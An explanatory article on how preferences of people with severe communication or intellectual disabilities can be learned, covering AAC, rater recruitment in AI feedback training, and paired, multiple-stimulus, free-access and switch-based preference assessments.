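# How AI Systems Can Learn the Preferences of People Who Cannot Easily Express Them

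## What makes a preference hard to express, and what do AI systems assume about it?

Some people can answer a question only with a switch press, a glance, a movement or a change of mood, and some have no agreed way of answering. Among them are people with severe or profound intellectual disability, advanced dementia, severe motor impairment, or little or no speech. Relatives, therapists and researchers find out what such a person wants by offering choices and watching what the person takes. They also teach augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes signs, picture boards, speech-generating devices and other ways to add to speech or replace it. Computers now help too, for instance by guessing a sentence from its first letters or running the lights and heating for someone who cannot reach the controls. Such a computer needs to learn what this particular person wants, which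 may differ from what most people want and from what the carer wants.

Suppose a man cannot speak, and the only movement he can rely on is pressing his head against a switch. A voice assistant controls his room. At nine each evening, it plays the question "Shall I open the window?" and waits ten seconds for a press, which means yes. One evening, the ten seconds pass without a press.

### Four obstacles

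A person who wants the window open may be unable to press a button to say so, perhaps because he is tired, has slipped in his chair, or needs more than ten seconds. Trouble producing a signal is typical of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses), some strokes and cerebral palsy, and it does not show how much the person understands. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances* distinguishes speech, the movement that produces spoken words, from language, the mental processing behind them. Expressing a preference can also be hard because it is slow. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine literate American adults who use speech-generating devices, and some needed up to seven minutes to answer one question. One of them often finds that a meeting has ended while he is still typing.

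Or the man can press but has no way to say what he wants. He wants the window open in an hour, or the fan instead, and he can't express either by answering a yes/no question. People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, face this obstacle, as do people who have never been taught a system of symbols. A device can also impose it. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, from ASHA, the American association of speech and hearing professionals, points out that someone using an aid that plays back recorded messages can say only what somebody has recorded.

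He may also have heard the words but not understood them, or he may not know that pressing the switch means yes. People with severe intellectual disability or dementia often don't understand the question. A better switch would not help with this, and even if he pressed it, the press might not indicate a preference.

The last possibility is that he understood but has not made up his mind. This happens to everyone sometimes, but it is a bigger obstacle for people who have had few chances to choose. Someone who has lived in one institution since childhood, for example, may have no view on where else to live. There may even be no preference to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona without preferring it. Adding a "cannot compare" button would not fully solve the problem, because people would have to distinguish incomparable options from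 ones they are unsure or indifferent about.

A diagnosis is a weak guide to which obstacle a person faces. Ireland's National Disability Authority, in its *Literature Review on Supporting Non Speaking and Minimally Speaking Autistic People*, notes that "non-speaking" also covers people who can speak but not reliably. Specialists consulted for *Prevalence of people who could benefit from augmentative and alternative communication* (Creer, Enderby and Judge, 2016) thought that many people with learning disabilities communicate at about the level of their other abilities, while some understand much more than they can express. A person with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) may face all four obstacles at once. PIMD means profound intellectual disability together with severe motor or sensory impairment, usually without symbolic language. Confusing the obstacles does harm because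 each needs a different remedy. For example, a paralysed woman is given simpler questions when she needs more time, or a man who did not understand the question is recorded as having agreed.

### How many people

The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. Beneteau and colleagues put people who use AAC at 0.5% to 1.5% of the population. But Creer and colleagues, one of the two sources they cite for that range, estimated that 536 in every 100,000 people in the UK, or about 0.5%, *could benefit* from AAC. Creer and colleagues took the prevalence of each condition from published studies and asked four to six specialist therapists what share of each group AAC would help. Dementia accounts for 123 of the 536, Parkinson's disease for 120, autism for 100, learning disabilities for 70.5 and stroke for 61.4. For profound and multiple learning disabilities, the British name for roughly the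 PIMD group, they give a prevalence of 36.7 per 100,000, which they scaled up from 81 people on one London borough's register.

Far fewer people have the equipment. ASHA cites a survey in which UK services knew of 0.0155% of people using powered communication aids, about one for every 35 who could benefit from some form of AAC, though many of those who could benefit would do better with signs or pictures. The usual worldwide figure is 97 million, but sources define it differently. ASHA describes it as the number of people who may benefit from AAC, whereas *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), from the RERC on AAC, a US research centre, describes it as the number who cannot rely on speech alone. None of these estimates is broken down by obstacle.

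### Choice, preference, interest and consent

Suppose the man does press the next evening. He has made a momentary choice to have the window open. If he presses on most evenings, in warm weather and cold, he probably has a lasting preference for a cool bedroom. His interest is what is good for him whether he wants it or not, so if he is prone to chest infections, a closed window may be in his interest. His sister and his doctor can argue about his interests without asking him anything, but they cannot determine his preferences that way.

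Consent is permission for someone to do a particular thing, such as for the assistant's maker to store a record of his presses. He can consent only if he understands the proposal and is free to refuse, and the law adds other conditions. Pressing for the window, even a hundred times, does not give the maker permission to store the record.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, often treats some of these as the same thing. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the usual approach assumes that preferences are stable and clear enough for a system to infer them from behaviour and then optimise for them. Preferences inferred at one point in time can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. They also cannot show whether a system respects people or gets its results by shaping what they come to want. For example, if the assistant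 offers the window every night and never the fan, the record will show many presses for the window, and anyone who reads it will conclude that the man loves fresh air.

### How AI systems learn what people want

Most current AI assistants are built on a language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word. Developers adjust the model using human judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, in which a paid rater chats with the model and picks the better of two replies at each turn. A second model learns to give higher scores to the replies raters picked, and the developers train the first model to write replies that score well. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of six families of models,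 reports that developers increasingly have another AI make the comparisons, following written principles.

After release, the assistant also learns from the person using it, mostly through instructions and corrections. Each way of expressing a preference to a system requires something different from the person.

| Method | What the person does | What the method needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
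| Instructions | Describes the wish in typed or spoken words | Can put the wish into language and knows what the system can do |
| Ratings | Gives each answer a score | Can read the answer and uses the scale consistently |
| Comparisons | Picks the better of two answers, or ranks several | Can take in all the options, and wants something close to one of them |
| Corrections | Edits a result or objects to it | Notices the mistake and can respond in time |

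Expressing preferences to an AI system takes effort even for people without disabilities. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes how raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and argues that researchers too often dismiss the design of such screens as a technical detail. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares telling an AI agent one's preferences with demonstrating them through choices. It lists people's inability to put their preferences fully into words as one reason such agents go wrong.

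One early interface that Shi described had a key for "can't tell" alongside the keys for left, right and a tie. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons on which a rater was unsure. That is sensible when there are many thousands of comparisons, but for a man who makes perhaps ten presses a week, some of them accidental, it would discard much of what there is to learn from.

OpenAI chose raters who agreed with one another 76% of the time, and Anthropic looked for strong writers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Both criteria produce cleaner data, but they also exclude anyone who writes with difficulty or answers inconsistently.

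### What happens when the person cannot do these things

Suppose the maker of the man's assistant adds a convenience: the assistant predicts from earlier evenings that he wants the window open, announces it, and opens the window unless he presses his switch to stop it. A missing press, which the assistant used to treat as a no, now counts as a yes. This design depends on users objecting when the prediction is wrong. Someone who can speak would object at once, but someone whose switch has slipped out of reach can't, and the assistant treats their silence as agreement.

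People who build AI systems have a documented habit of discarding data that nobody can interpret. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion in companies that make AI products, quotes a data scientist who found that some of the recordings in a speech dataset were unintelligible. A colleague said that these most likely included people with speech disabilities. Nobody confirmed this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left the recordings out.

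When a system doesn't know what a person wants, the easiest substitute is what the average user wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The paper explains that if someone wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered an apple or a banana, the choice will never reveal it. The same is true of the man and his window. Pooling people's answers makes this worse. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that two-way comparisons lose conditional wishes, such as "not by default, but yes if I ask", and that majority taste obscures strong dislikes. All of these respondents could read the options and answer, so a person who cannot reject the default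 has even less chance than they did of showing that it is wrong.

The carer's views can also stand in for the man's. Whoever sets up the assistant types the instructions, scores the results and corrects the mistakes, and unless the software keeps separate records, it attributes all of this to the man. The carer may know him very well and be right most of the time, but the record can't show when the carer is wrong. Datasets about disability have a similar weakness. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes VizWiz, a large collection of visual data from blind people, in which sighted crowd workers supply the labels and accuracy is judged by whether those workers agree with one another.

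### Are disabled people among those who give the feedback?

Developers have published little about the people who help train recent models. OpenAI published the age, gender, education and location of the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, but Chalkidis found no such information for GPT-4 or its successors. Google's documentation for Gemini mentions gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity, but only for "certain" projects. The United Nations, in *Leaving no one behind* (2025), also complains of a lack of statistics on disabled people and AI.

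Where figures exist, the overall share of disabled raters is a poor measure of how many have trouble expressing preferences. In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early Google chatbot, 12% of one pool of raters reported a disability, fairly close to the roughly 16% of the world's population with a significant disability. But that 12% combines difficulties with vision, hearing, movement, speech, learning and mental health. Among the 143 raters whom Bai and colleagues surveyed, about nine in ten reported no disability and only one reported a cognitive difficulty. The form had no entry for speech. In the survey for *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark of everyday chores for robots, only 5.74% of respondents reported a disability, although the paper names disabled and elderly people as likely beneficiaries.

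Other projects have done better at recruiting disabled people. In *STAR* (2024), which paid people to probe language models for faults and judge the results, only 45.7% of participants reported having no disability. Nine of the 30 people in the main study of *Label from Somewhere* (2026) were disabled. Both show that recruitment is possible, but neither provided the feedback used to train a major commercial model. Zhang and colleagues' much larger dataset, with 233,319 comparisons, balances its raters on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on disability.

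Judgments of whether an AI system's answer is harmful depend partly on who makes them. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts about disability, put them to three language models from 2024 and 2025, and had four evaluators with disabilities judge the 525 answers. The evaluators' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. They classed 23.6% of the answers as harmful, including some to ordinary questions. Two evaluators judged each answer, and they disagreed on more than a quarter of them. Each evaluator gave the highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own disability. The hundred or more disabled people who helped define the harms were recruited through an employee network and took part in hour-long online workshops, so the study was designed around people who can hold a job and follow an online meeting.

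Wider recruitment would bring in many people who use AAC and read well, like those Beneteau and colleagues interviewed, but not people with advanced dementia or PIMD, because the task requires reading two passages and picking one. Other people's ratings, including those of disabled raters, also can't settle whether the man wants his window open tonight. To learn that, somebody has to show him the options more than once, in a form he can take in, and watch what he does.

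## How can the preferences of someone who does not speak be found by offering choices?

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Their main tool is the preference assessment, a structured test that offers items repeatedly and ranks them by what the person chooses, approaches or uses. Most versions come from behaviour analysts, who study how the consequences of an action affect how often someone repeats it. They wanted to find rewards that would help people with severe or profound intellectual disability learn, and they couldn't ask them what they liked. The options are therefore mostly snacks, toys, music and brief attention, which a teacher can supply at once. In *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*, Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996) asked families what their children liked, but left out anything that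 nobody could provide in a classroom or living room, such as a pony ride.

### One item at a time

*Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* describes a procedure that Pace and colleagues published in 1985 as one of the first attempts to assess preferences in people who do not speak. Pace's team used sixteen items, including a mirror, a beeper, coffee grounds, juice, an ice pack, a rocking chair, a fan and a hug. The tester presented the items repeatedly, one at a time, and an observer recorded whether the person approached each one. Items that the person approached on more than 80% of trials counted as highly preferred.

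An approach response is a movement, look or sound toward an item. Fisher and colleagues counted movement toward the item with any part of the body within five seconds, so a turn of the head or a shift of the eyes counted the same as a reach. Pace's team also counted smiling at the item, handling it and eating it. Counting small movements lets people who cannot lift an arm take part, but it also makes it easier for a hopeful observer to see a response that isn't there. For this reason, a second observer usually scores many of the trials independently. In Fisher and colleagues' study of six children and teenagers, a second observer scored about 92% of the trials, and the two agreed 98% of the time. This agreement shows that they saw the same movements, but the movements may not have meant that the person liked the item.

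A person shows avoidance by pushing an item aside, turning away from it or making a sound of protest. Avoidance needs its own column on the score sheet. Suppose a tester holds out an ice pack ten times, and a woman reaches for it twice, pushes it away six times and does nothing twice. The ice pack's approach score is 20% and its avoidance score is 60%. If she reaches for a fan twice and ignores it eight times, the fan's approach score is also 20%, but its avoidance score is 0%. A carer who sees only the approach scores might offer her the ice pack as readily as the fan.

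### Two at a time

Some people approach nearly every item they are offered, so offering items one at a time doesn't show which they prefer. If a man takes a cracker every time he is offered one, and does the same with juice, both items score 100%. *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992), by Wayne Fisher and five colleagues, addressed this problem with a paired-stimulus assessment, in which the tester offers every possible pair of items, one pair at a time, and the person chooses one item from each.

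Fisher and colleagues later set out the steps in full. The tester puts two items 0.7 metres apart, about the same distance in front of the person, and waits five seconds. If the person approaches one of them, the tester hands it over for five seconds and removes the other. If the person goes for both at once, the tester blocks the move. If the person approaches neither, the tester lets them try each item, offers the pair again for five seconds, and goes on to the next pair if there is still no response. Some options need acting out, so to offer clapping, for example, a therapist claps for five seconds. An item's score is the percentage of its trials on which the person took it.

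In the 1992 study, people with severe or profound disabilities went through both procedures. They could then earn items from the two rankings by doing different things, such as sitting in one chair or another. Offering items in pairs separated them more clearly than presenting them singly, and better predicted which items people would work for. Earlier laboratory research gave reason to expect this, because a large reward and a small one can produce much the same effort when each is offered alone, but effort shifts toward the larger one when both are available. The comparison may have favoured pairs somewhat, though, because the final test was also a choice between two things.

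### A worked example

Suppose the staff of a day centre want to know what a woman who does not speak enjoys. They pick six items: music, juice, a hand massage, a fan, a torch and a mirror. These make 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). The staff offer each pair twice, with the items swapping sides the second time. That makes 30 trials, and each item appears in 10 of them.

The table gives the number of times she took the item in the row when its rival was the item in the column.

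| Item | Music | Juice | Massage | Fan | Torch | Mirror | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Juice | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Massage | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Fan | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Torch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Mirror | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

She took music on 90% of its trials, juice on 80%, massage and the fan on 50% each, the torch on 20% and the mirror on 10%. According to Thiessen (2009), in *Evaluation of Mixed Multiple- and Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessments with Adults*, researchers typically call an item preferred if the person takes it on at least 80% of its trials. Music and juice both qualify, but she took music only one more time than juice, and she took each once when the two were offered together, so the staff shouldn't conclude that she likes music more. The totals add up to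 30 because she took something on every trial. If she had taken nothing on four trials, they would add up to 26.

Suppose she always takes whatever is on her left, perhaps because her right arm is weak or she sees poorly on that side. Each item is on the left in five of its ten trials, so every item scores 50%. Scores near 50% could also mean that she likes all six items equally, so the staff should count the sides as well as the items. She has a side bias if she took the left-hand item in all 30 trials, and probably doesn't if she took it in about 15.

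Without the swap, a side bias can look like a preference. Suppose the staff offer each pair only once and always put the item that comes first on their list on the left. The same woman takes music in five trials out of five, juice in four, massage in three, the fan in two, the torch in one and the mirror in none. These counts follow the order of the staff's list, but they could easily be mistaken for a clear ranking of her preferences.

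Offering each pair again with the sides swapped doubles the work, and the number of pairs grows quickly as items are added. Sixteen items make 120 pairs, which took Fisher and colleagues about an hour to offer once. In *Evaluating two iterations of a paired stimulus preference assessment*, MacNaul, Nguyen and colleagues tried both versions with seven people. Offering each pair once took an average of 6.6 minutes, and offering it twice took 12.9 minutes. The rankings agreed closely, and side bias did not differ significantly, although a study of seven people could easily miss a modest difference. A tester who is short of time could offer each pair once, with the sides chosen at random, and add the second round only if the person picked one side much more often than the other.

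A side bias is often partial, and researchers can measure how strong it is. Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026), in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, divided a playroom in half. A therapist who chatted and played with the child changed sides every two minutes, and the team recorded where the child went. They fitted an equation from research on animal choice:

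log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Here, B₁ and B₂ are the time the child spends on each side, and R₁ and R₂ are how much company each side offers. *a* measures how closely the child's time follows the amount of company, and *b* measures the child's bias toward one side regardless of the company there. There is no bias if *b* is 1, while a *b* of 3 means the child spends three times as long on the first side even when both sides offer the same amount of company.

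The study included four children who had at first shown little interest in where the therapist was. The team used a paired test with moving pictures on a tablet to find out what kinds of play each child liked, such as throwing a ball back and forth. When the therapist offered these instead of general chat, three of the four followed the therapist more closely and their side bias shrank. A side bias can therefore mean that neither option appeals to the person, so it makes sense to try better options before concluding that someone can't choose.

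### Several at once

Offering more items at a time requires fewer trials. *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences* (DeLeon and Iwata, 1996) compared offering items in pairs with two ways of offering them in a row, which differed in whether the chosen item went back into the row for the next trial. Seven adults with profound developmental disabilities took all three tests, with seven items each.

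Removing the chosen item worked better than putting it back. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with those from pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the test took less than half as long as the one with pairs. Putting the item back gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.61 and left more items that nobody picked, because someone who loves crisps can take crisps every time. DeLeon and Iwata checked whether people would work for items that they had ignored when the chosen item was put back but had picked in the other formats. Three of the four people tested did, so they had wanted these items, only less than something else in the row.

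In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, testers worked with two people, Dorothy and Luka, using the version that removes each item once it is chosen. They set out six items in a row and asked the person to choose one. After letting the person have it for 30 seconds, they took it away, moved the leftmost remaining item to the right end and asked again, repeating this until the person had chosen all six.

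Testers often run three such rounds and divide the number of times the person chose an item by the number of times it was available. An item chosen first in every round scores 3 out of 3, or 100%. One chosen second every time scores 3 out of 6, or 50%, because it was also available when the person made their first choice in each round. With six items, one that is always chosen last scores 3 out of 18, or 17%.

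Moving the items along after each choice does not remove side bias. If the row starts as A, B, C, D, E, F, someone who always takes the leftmost item will choose A, C, E, B, F and D, in that order, which looks like a real ranking. The tester has to start each round with a different arrangement and see whether the same items are still chosen first.

Offering items in rows instead of pairs can save considerable time. Thiessen tested five adults with moderate to profound disabilities on eight foods, and the test took an average of 56 trials with pairs and 20 with rows. The two rankings agreed only moderately, but the top food from each was something the person would work for. A hybrid test, which used rows of four and then a few pairs, took 29 trials, and its ranking matched the one from pairs no better than the ranking from rows did.

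A row is harder for the person, however, because they have to look over six or eight things and keep them apart. Thiessen describes a study by Davies and colleagues in which four of nine adults had a different favourite in the row than in the paired test. They generally chose the paired-test favourite more often as the row got shorter, which suggests that the number of items had been the problem. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* reports a similar experience with a client called Farah, for whom two rounds with a row of six toys gave no clear order. The clinicians then ran 30 paired trials with the same six toys, as in the day-centre example, and got a full ranking with bubbles at the top and a book at the bottom.

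Running fewer rounds also has a drawback, because it can change which item comes out on top. Thiessen cites an analysis by Graff and Ciccone of 27 sets of results, each from seven rounds with a row of items. If the testers had stopped after three rounds, the top item would have been the same in 19 of the 27. That may be good enough for choosing a snack, but it is weak support for a decision that will be hard to change later.

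### Everything at once

In a free-access test, the tester leaves all the items within reach and measures how long the person spends with each. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, the testers set out seven items for another participant, Anna, for ten minutes and invited her to choose anything she liked. If someone spends four of the ten minutes with a photo album, the album scores 40%.

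In a free-access test, no one takes items away, which matters a great deal for some people. Kang, Lang and colleagues, in *Problem Behavior During Preference Assessments*, ran paired, row and free-access tests five times each with two children whose problem behaviour was a way of getting things. Both children showed the behaviour in the paired and row tests, but neither did in the free-access test. However, one item can take up a whole free-access session. If someone offered seven items spends nine minutes with an album, staff learn that it is a clear favourite but learn almost nothing about the other six. The time spent on an item can also be a misleading measure of preference, because looking through an album takes longer than eating a biscuit.

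### Will the person work for it?

All these tests record what someone does when an item is in front of them, but a person may reach for something out of habit or curiosity. A reinforcer test checks the ranking against a different behaviour. A reinforcer is anything that makes people repeat the action that brought it, so the tester picks a simple action, gives the item only when the person does it, and counts how often they do it.

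For five of their six participants, Fisher and colleagues used two chairs, or two squares of tape on the floor for the children who resisted sitting. At first, the children got nothing for sitting in either chair. The therapist then taught each child that sitting in one chair earned one item and sitting in the other earned a different one, and observers timed how long the child spent in each during ten-minute sessions. The therapist later stopped giving the items, then started again. If a child's time in a chair falls when the item stops and rises when it comes back, the likely cause is the item rather than a growing liking for the chair itself.

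The two items in this test were the favourites from two separate choice tests, one using Pace's standard set and the other using things the families had suggested. The families' suggestions produced the stronger rewards, so it helps to ask people who know the child before drawing up the list.

A reinforcer test can also check lower-ranked items as well as the favourite. Thiessen describes a study in which Carr, Nicholson and Higbee tested the highest, middle and lowest items from three autistic children's rankings. The children worked most for the highest item. The middle item raised two children's efforts slightly, and the lowest had little or no effect on any of them. This is better evidence for a ranking than a success with the favourite alone, because it shows that the order reflects how well the items motivate the child.

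The action a person uses to earn an item can be very small. In *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent*, a teenager called Gerard earned items by looking. He made the required look 0.35 times a minute when everything was free, 1.20 times when it earned him music, and 1.07 times when it earned him beads. An O-ball raised the rate only slightly, to 0.40. Gerard also injured himself more when he had to earn things, between 1.67 and 10.06 times a minute, compared with 1.15 when they were free. The clinicians changed his seating to try to reduce this. Because a reinforcer test withholds things the person may badly want, staff need to decide beforehand when they will stop it.

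### Choosing between kinds of company

People can prefer some forms of social interaction to others. In *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026) worked with two autistic teenagers, Marley and Alex. They interviewed carers, watched videos of the boys with carers, and noted what each boy asked for when an adult ignored him. From this they identified six forms of interaction for Marley and seven for Alex. Interactions such as head rubs and conversations can't be laid out side by side like objects, so the team used photographs of them, plus a blank card that brought nothing. Before the choices began, each boy picked every card on its own and received what it stood for.

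Marley chose head rubs on 91.7% of the trials that offered them, and eye contact on 22.2% of the trials that offered it. Measured the same way, Alex chose "copy me", in which the adult repeats his words in the same tone, on 92.9%, and talk about his schedule on 32.2%. Neither boy ever took the blank card. Neither boy's favourite was praise, which many teachers use as a reward without asking.

The team then let the boys earn the interactions by touching targets. When every interaction was available, Marley touched the target for head rubs 13.1 times a minute and never touched the one for eye contact. When head rubs were unavailable, he touched the eye-contact target 5.9 times a minute and a target that brought nothing 0.2 times a minute. An option may rank low only because the person wants other things more, so a carer who can't provide the favourite may still have something to offer.

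In the last two experiments, the boys learned eight-step tasks, such as building with LEGO or stuffing envelopes, in eight sets of three. In every set, they first mastered the task that earned their favourite interaction. The evidence for the bottom of the ranking is weaker, because in five of the eight sets the task that earned nothing took fewer trials than the one that earned the least-chosen interaction. Newman and colleagues suspect that the frequent company throughout the sessions kept the boys working on all three tasks. Both boys speak and had shown that they could match photographs to spoken descriptions. Someone who does not understand photographs would need to experience each interaction directly.

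### Tests that use a switch

Someone who cannot reach or point may still be able to press a switch, and a computer can count the presses. Switch research began almost as early as the single-item test. Fisher and colleagues list a 1986 study by Dattilo among those that tested whether people would work for particular rewards but did not first rank a larger set of rewards.

Giulio Lancioni's group in Italy has built current systems from ordinary parts. *Basic Technology to Support Stimulation Access, Activity, and Correct Posture* (Lancioni, 2026) describes nine adults aged 27 to 59 with severe or profound intellectual disability and blindness or very little sight. The team began with a single-item test of music that staff had suggested, playing three short segments of each piece at least ten times on different occasions. They kept a piece if its segments seemed to make the person smile, become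 alert or react well in some other way at least half the time.

The participants then sat at a desk with two pressure sensors, each about six centimetres across. A smartphone prompted them to choose music, for example by a singer or a band, and touching a sensor played one minute of the matching music. Between pieces, they did light exercise, such as putting objects into a tall carton. On average, participants started between 94.7% and 99.4% of the pieces without help, whereas before the programme they had done at most about a quarter of the music and exercise responses unaided. Eight of the nine showed more signs of happiness in these sessions than in their usual activity room.

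This is good evidence that people with very severe disabilities can learn to turn on music for themselves, but weaker evidence about which music they wanted. The smartphone repeated its instruction every ten seconds until the person responded, so people may have touched a sensor at times only because they were told to. The study also measured how many pieces each person started, but not which sensor they favoured. To test preferences with the desk, the team would have to count the touches on each sensor and swap the music between them. Behaviorist Book Club's *Innovation of a reinforcer preference assessment with the difficult to test*, a summary of a 2011 study by Saunders and colleagues, describes a test of this kind for six adults with profound intellectual disability. Each of two switches turned on a different toy, and the testers reversed the sides between sessions.

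A reinforcer test needs only a single switch. For the man with the head switch, the voice assistant in his room could run his fan for ten seconds after each press on some evenings and do nothing on others. If he presses far more on the fan evenings, and the difference persists over several switches between the two conditions, he wants the fan. It would be harder to learn this way whether he prefers the fan to music, because people often work about equally hard for two rewards when each is offered alone.

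### Software that coaches the staff

In a survey of professionals who work with children with developmental disabilities, the main reason for not running preference assessments regularly was lack of time, followed by not knowing how. A 2024 trial tested whether an AI-based tablet app called GAINS could help with both problems. The app gives the tester step-by-step instructions on the screen and through a headset, records the learner's choices and calculates the ranking.

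Five university students studying communication disorders who had never run a preference assessment tested people with a row of five items over three rounds. They alternated between the app and written instructions with a paper score sheet. An observer checked them against a list of 137 details, such as whether they waited ten seconds for a choice and moved the items along between trials. With the app, the students got 94% of these right and took just under 13 minutes. With paper, they got 84% right and took a little over 19 minutes.

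The biggest difference was in the arithmetic. With paper, the students worked out the ranking wrongly in 16 of 35 sessions, and one student got it wrong every time, while nobody made this mistake with the app. Such a mistake can undo a test that the person took part in well, because the staff will then rely on an incorrect chart and offer the wrong thing.

In most sessions, however, the "learner" was an adult following a script, and in the rest it was one of two young children without disabilities. Their choices were easy to read. The app was also compared only with written instructions, and an experienced colleague might have taught the students just as well. The student watched the learner and entered the result, so GAINS did not have to recognise a choice. Recognising a choice would be the hardest part with someone whose only response is a brief turn of the eyes.

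## When do these choice tests give a wrong or empty answer?

Choice tests fail most often with people who have the fewest other ways to communicate. Someone who hardly moves may score zero on every item. Other failures are harder to spot because the test still produces a clear ranking that staff have no reason to doubt.

### People who hardly move, or answer late

A choice test can credit the wrong item if the tester doesn't wait long enough for a response. Suppose a man needs twelve seconds to turn his head, and the tester waits only five. He starts turning toward the music, but by the time he finishes, the tester has replaced it with a glass of juice. The tester then records that he chose the juice and didn't respond to the music. A second observer would record the same thing, so agreement between observers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

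The tests work for many people with profound disabilities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Reinforcer Identification Processes* (Green, Reid and colleagues, 1991) reports four experiments involving 18 people with profound multiple disabilities. High-scoring items were likely to work as rewards in training programmes, and lower-scoring items did not work. But Fisher and colleagues point out that, for half of the people, the standard menu included at most one high-scoring item.

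Ivancic and Bailey (1996), in *Current Limits to Reinforcer Identification for Some Persons with Profound Multiple Disabilities*, compared ten people whom staff found very hard to teach with five others. They offered 17 items one at a time and counted smiling at an item or turning toward it as well as reaching. All five people in the comparison group approached at least one item on 80% or more of its trials, but only two of the other ten did. When people could then earn an item with a simple action, this worked for four of the five and none of the ten, so three people would not work for an item they had approached that often. According to Spevack, Wright and colleagues (2008), in *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children*, the comparison group moved during 99% of the observation intervals and the ten during 51%. The two groups also differed in how long they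 took to respond.

Logan, Jacobs and colleagues (2001), in *Preferences and Reinforcers for Students With Profound Multiple Disabilities*, adapted the test for six such students. They started with items that carers suggested, gave students 30 seconds with an item each time they approached it, and counted smiles and laughs. The adapted test identified at least one preferred item for every student. But when the students had to press a switch to get that item, it had either no effect or an inconsistent effect on their pressing. Logan and Gast (2001), in *Conducting Preference Assessments and Reinforcer Testing for Individuals With Profound Multiple Disabilities*, found a similar problem in a review of 13 published studies.

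These results don't show that the students were indifferent to the items. A student may want music and still not press for it, because pressing is tiring or she hasn't yet learned that the switch turns the music on. Ivancic and Bailey ran as few as three ten-minute sessions in each condition, which is very little time for someone who moves slowly. In an earlier experiment by Spevack's group, two children's favourite activities worked as rewards for looking but not for pressing a switch, which also suggests that the problem was the pressing.

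One remedy is to wait longer and count passive approach, which means looking at an item, turning toward it or smiling. Spevack and colleagues offered three children up to 12 activities, ten times each, and waited up to a minute for a response. One boy, who had moved during only 3% of the intervals observed in class, never reached for anything in the test. But he passively approached a green torch on 82% of its trials and a hand rub on 8%. The other boy's scores ranged from 100% to 0%, and the girl's from 50% to 9%.

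Some of these scores may reflect attention more than liking. Looks or turns made up 93% of the first boy's passive approaches, and people tend to look at a bright light whether or not they enjoy it. When he could earn activities by pressing a switch with his head, he pressed 0.23 times a minute for the torch and 0.27 times for the hand rub. The girl pressed 0.43 times a minute for a musical toy, one of her favourites, and 0.10 times for her lowest-ranked activity. The team did not measure how often the children pressed when pressing earned nothing, so the boy may have liked both activities or neither.

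The action a test requires can also change its result. Dutt (2010), in *The effects of skill training on preference*, worked with two people with severe to profound multiple disabilities, who could turn on toys with a large switch or by working the toys' own knobs and dials. Their measured preferences varied with the testing method. After they learned to work the toys by hand, they did so more and used the switch less. A ranking of toys can therefore partly reflect how easy each toy is to operate.

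A single movement can be enough to choose between two things. Muriel and Richard Saunders (2011), in *Innovation of a Reinforcer Preference Assessment with the Difficult to Test*, gave each of six adults one switch that controlled both options. Holding it down might play music, for example, while a vibrating device ran whenever it wasn't pressed. After six sessions, the testers swapped the two. Someone who never pressed the switch would get each option for six sessions, so doing nothing could not look like a preference. Four of the six adults showed a preference in at least one comparison. In an earlier version, the testers swapped the options every day, and only two of ten people showed a clear preference, perhaps because they had to relearn the switch each time.

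The same swap would help with the voice assistant that opens the window unless the man presses his switch. In alternate weeks, it could keep the window shut unless he presses the switch. If he never presses it under either rule, the test doesn't show whether he wants the window open.

### What is on the menu

People tend to choose food over everything else in these tests. In *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items*, Miller, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested three autistic children aged four and five who communicated by handing over pictures. The team ranked six foods and six toys separately, then compared each child's top three foods with their top three toys, two items at a time. All three children chose each of these foods, all sweets, more often than any of the toys. Behaviour analysts call this displacement and have found it in children and adults in several settings.

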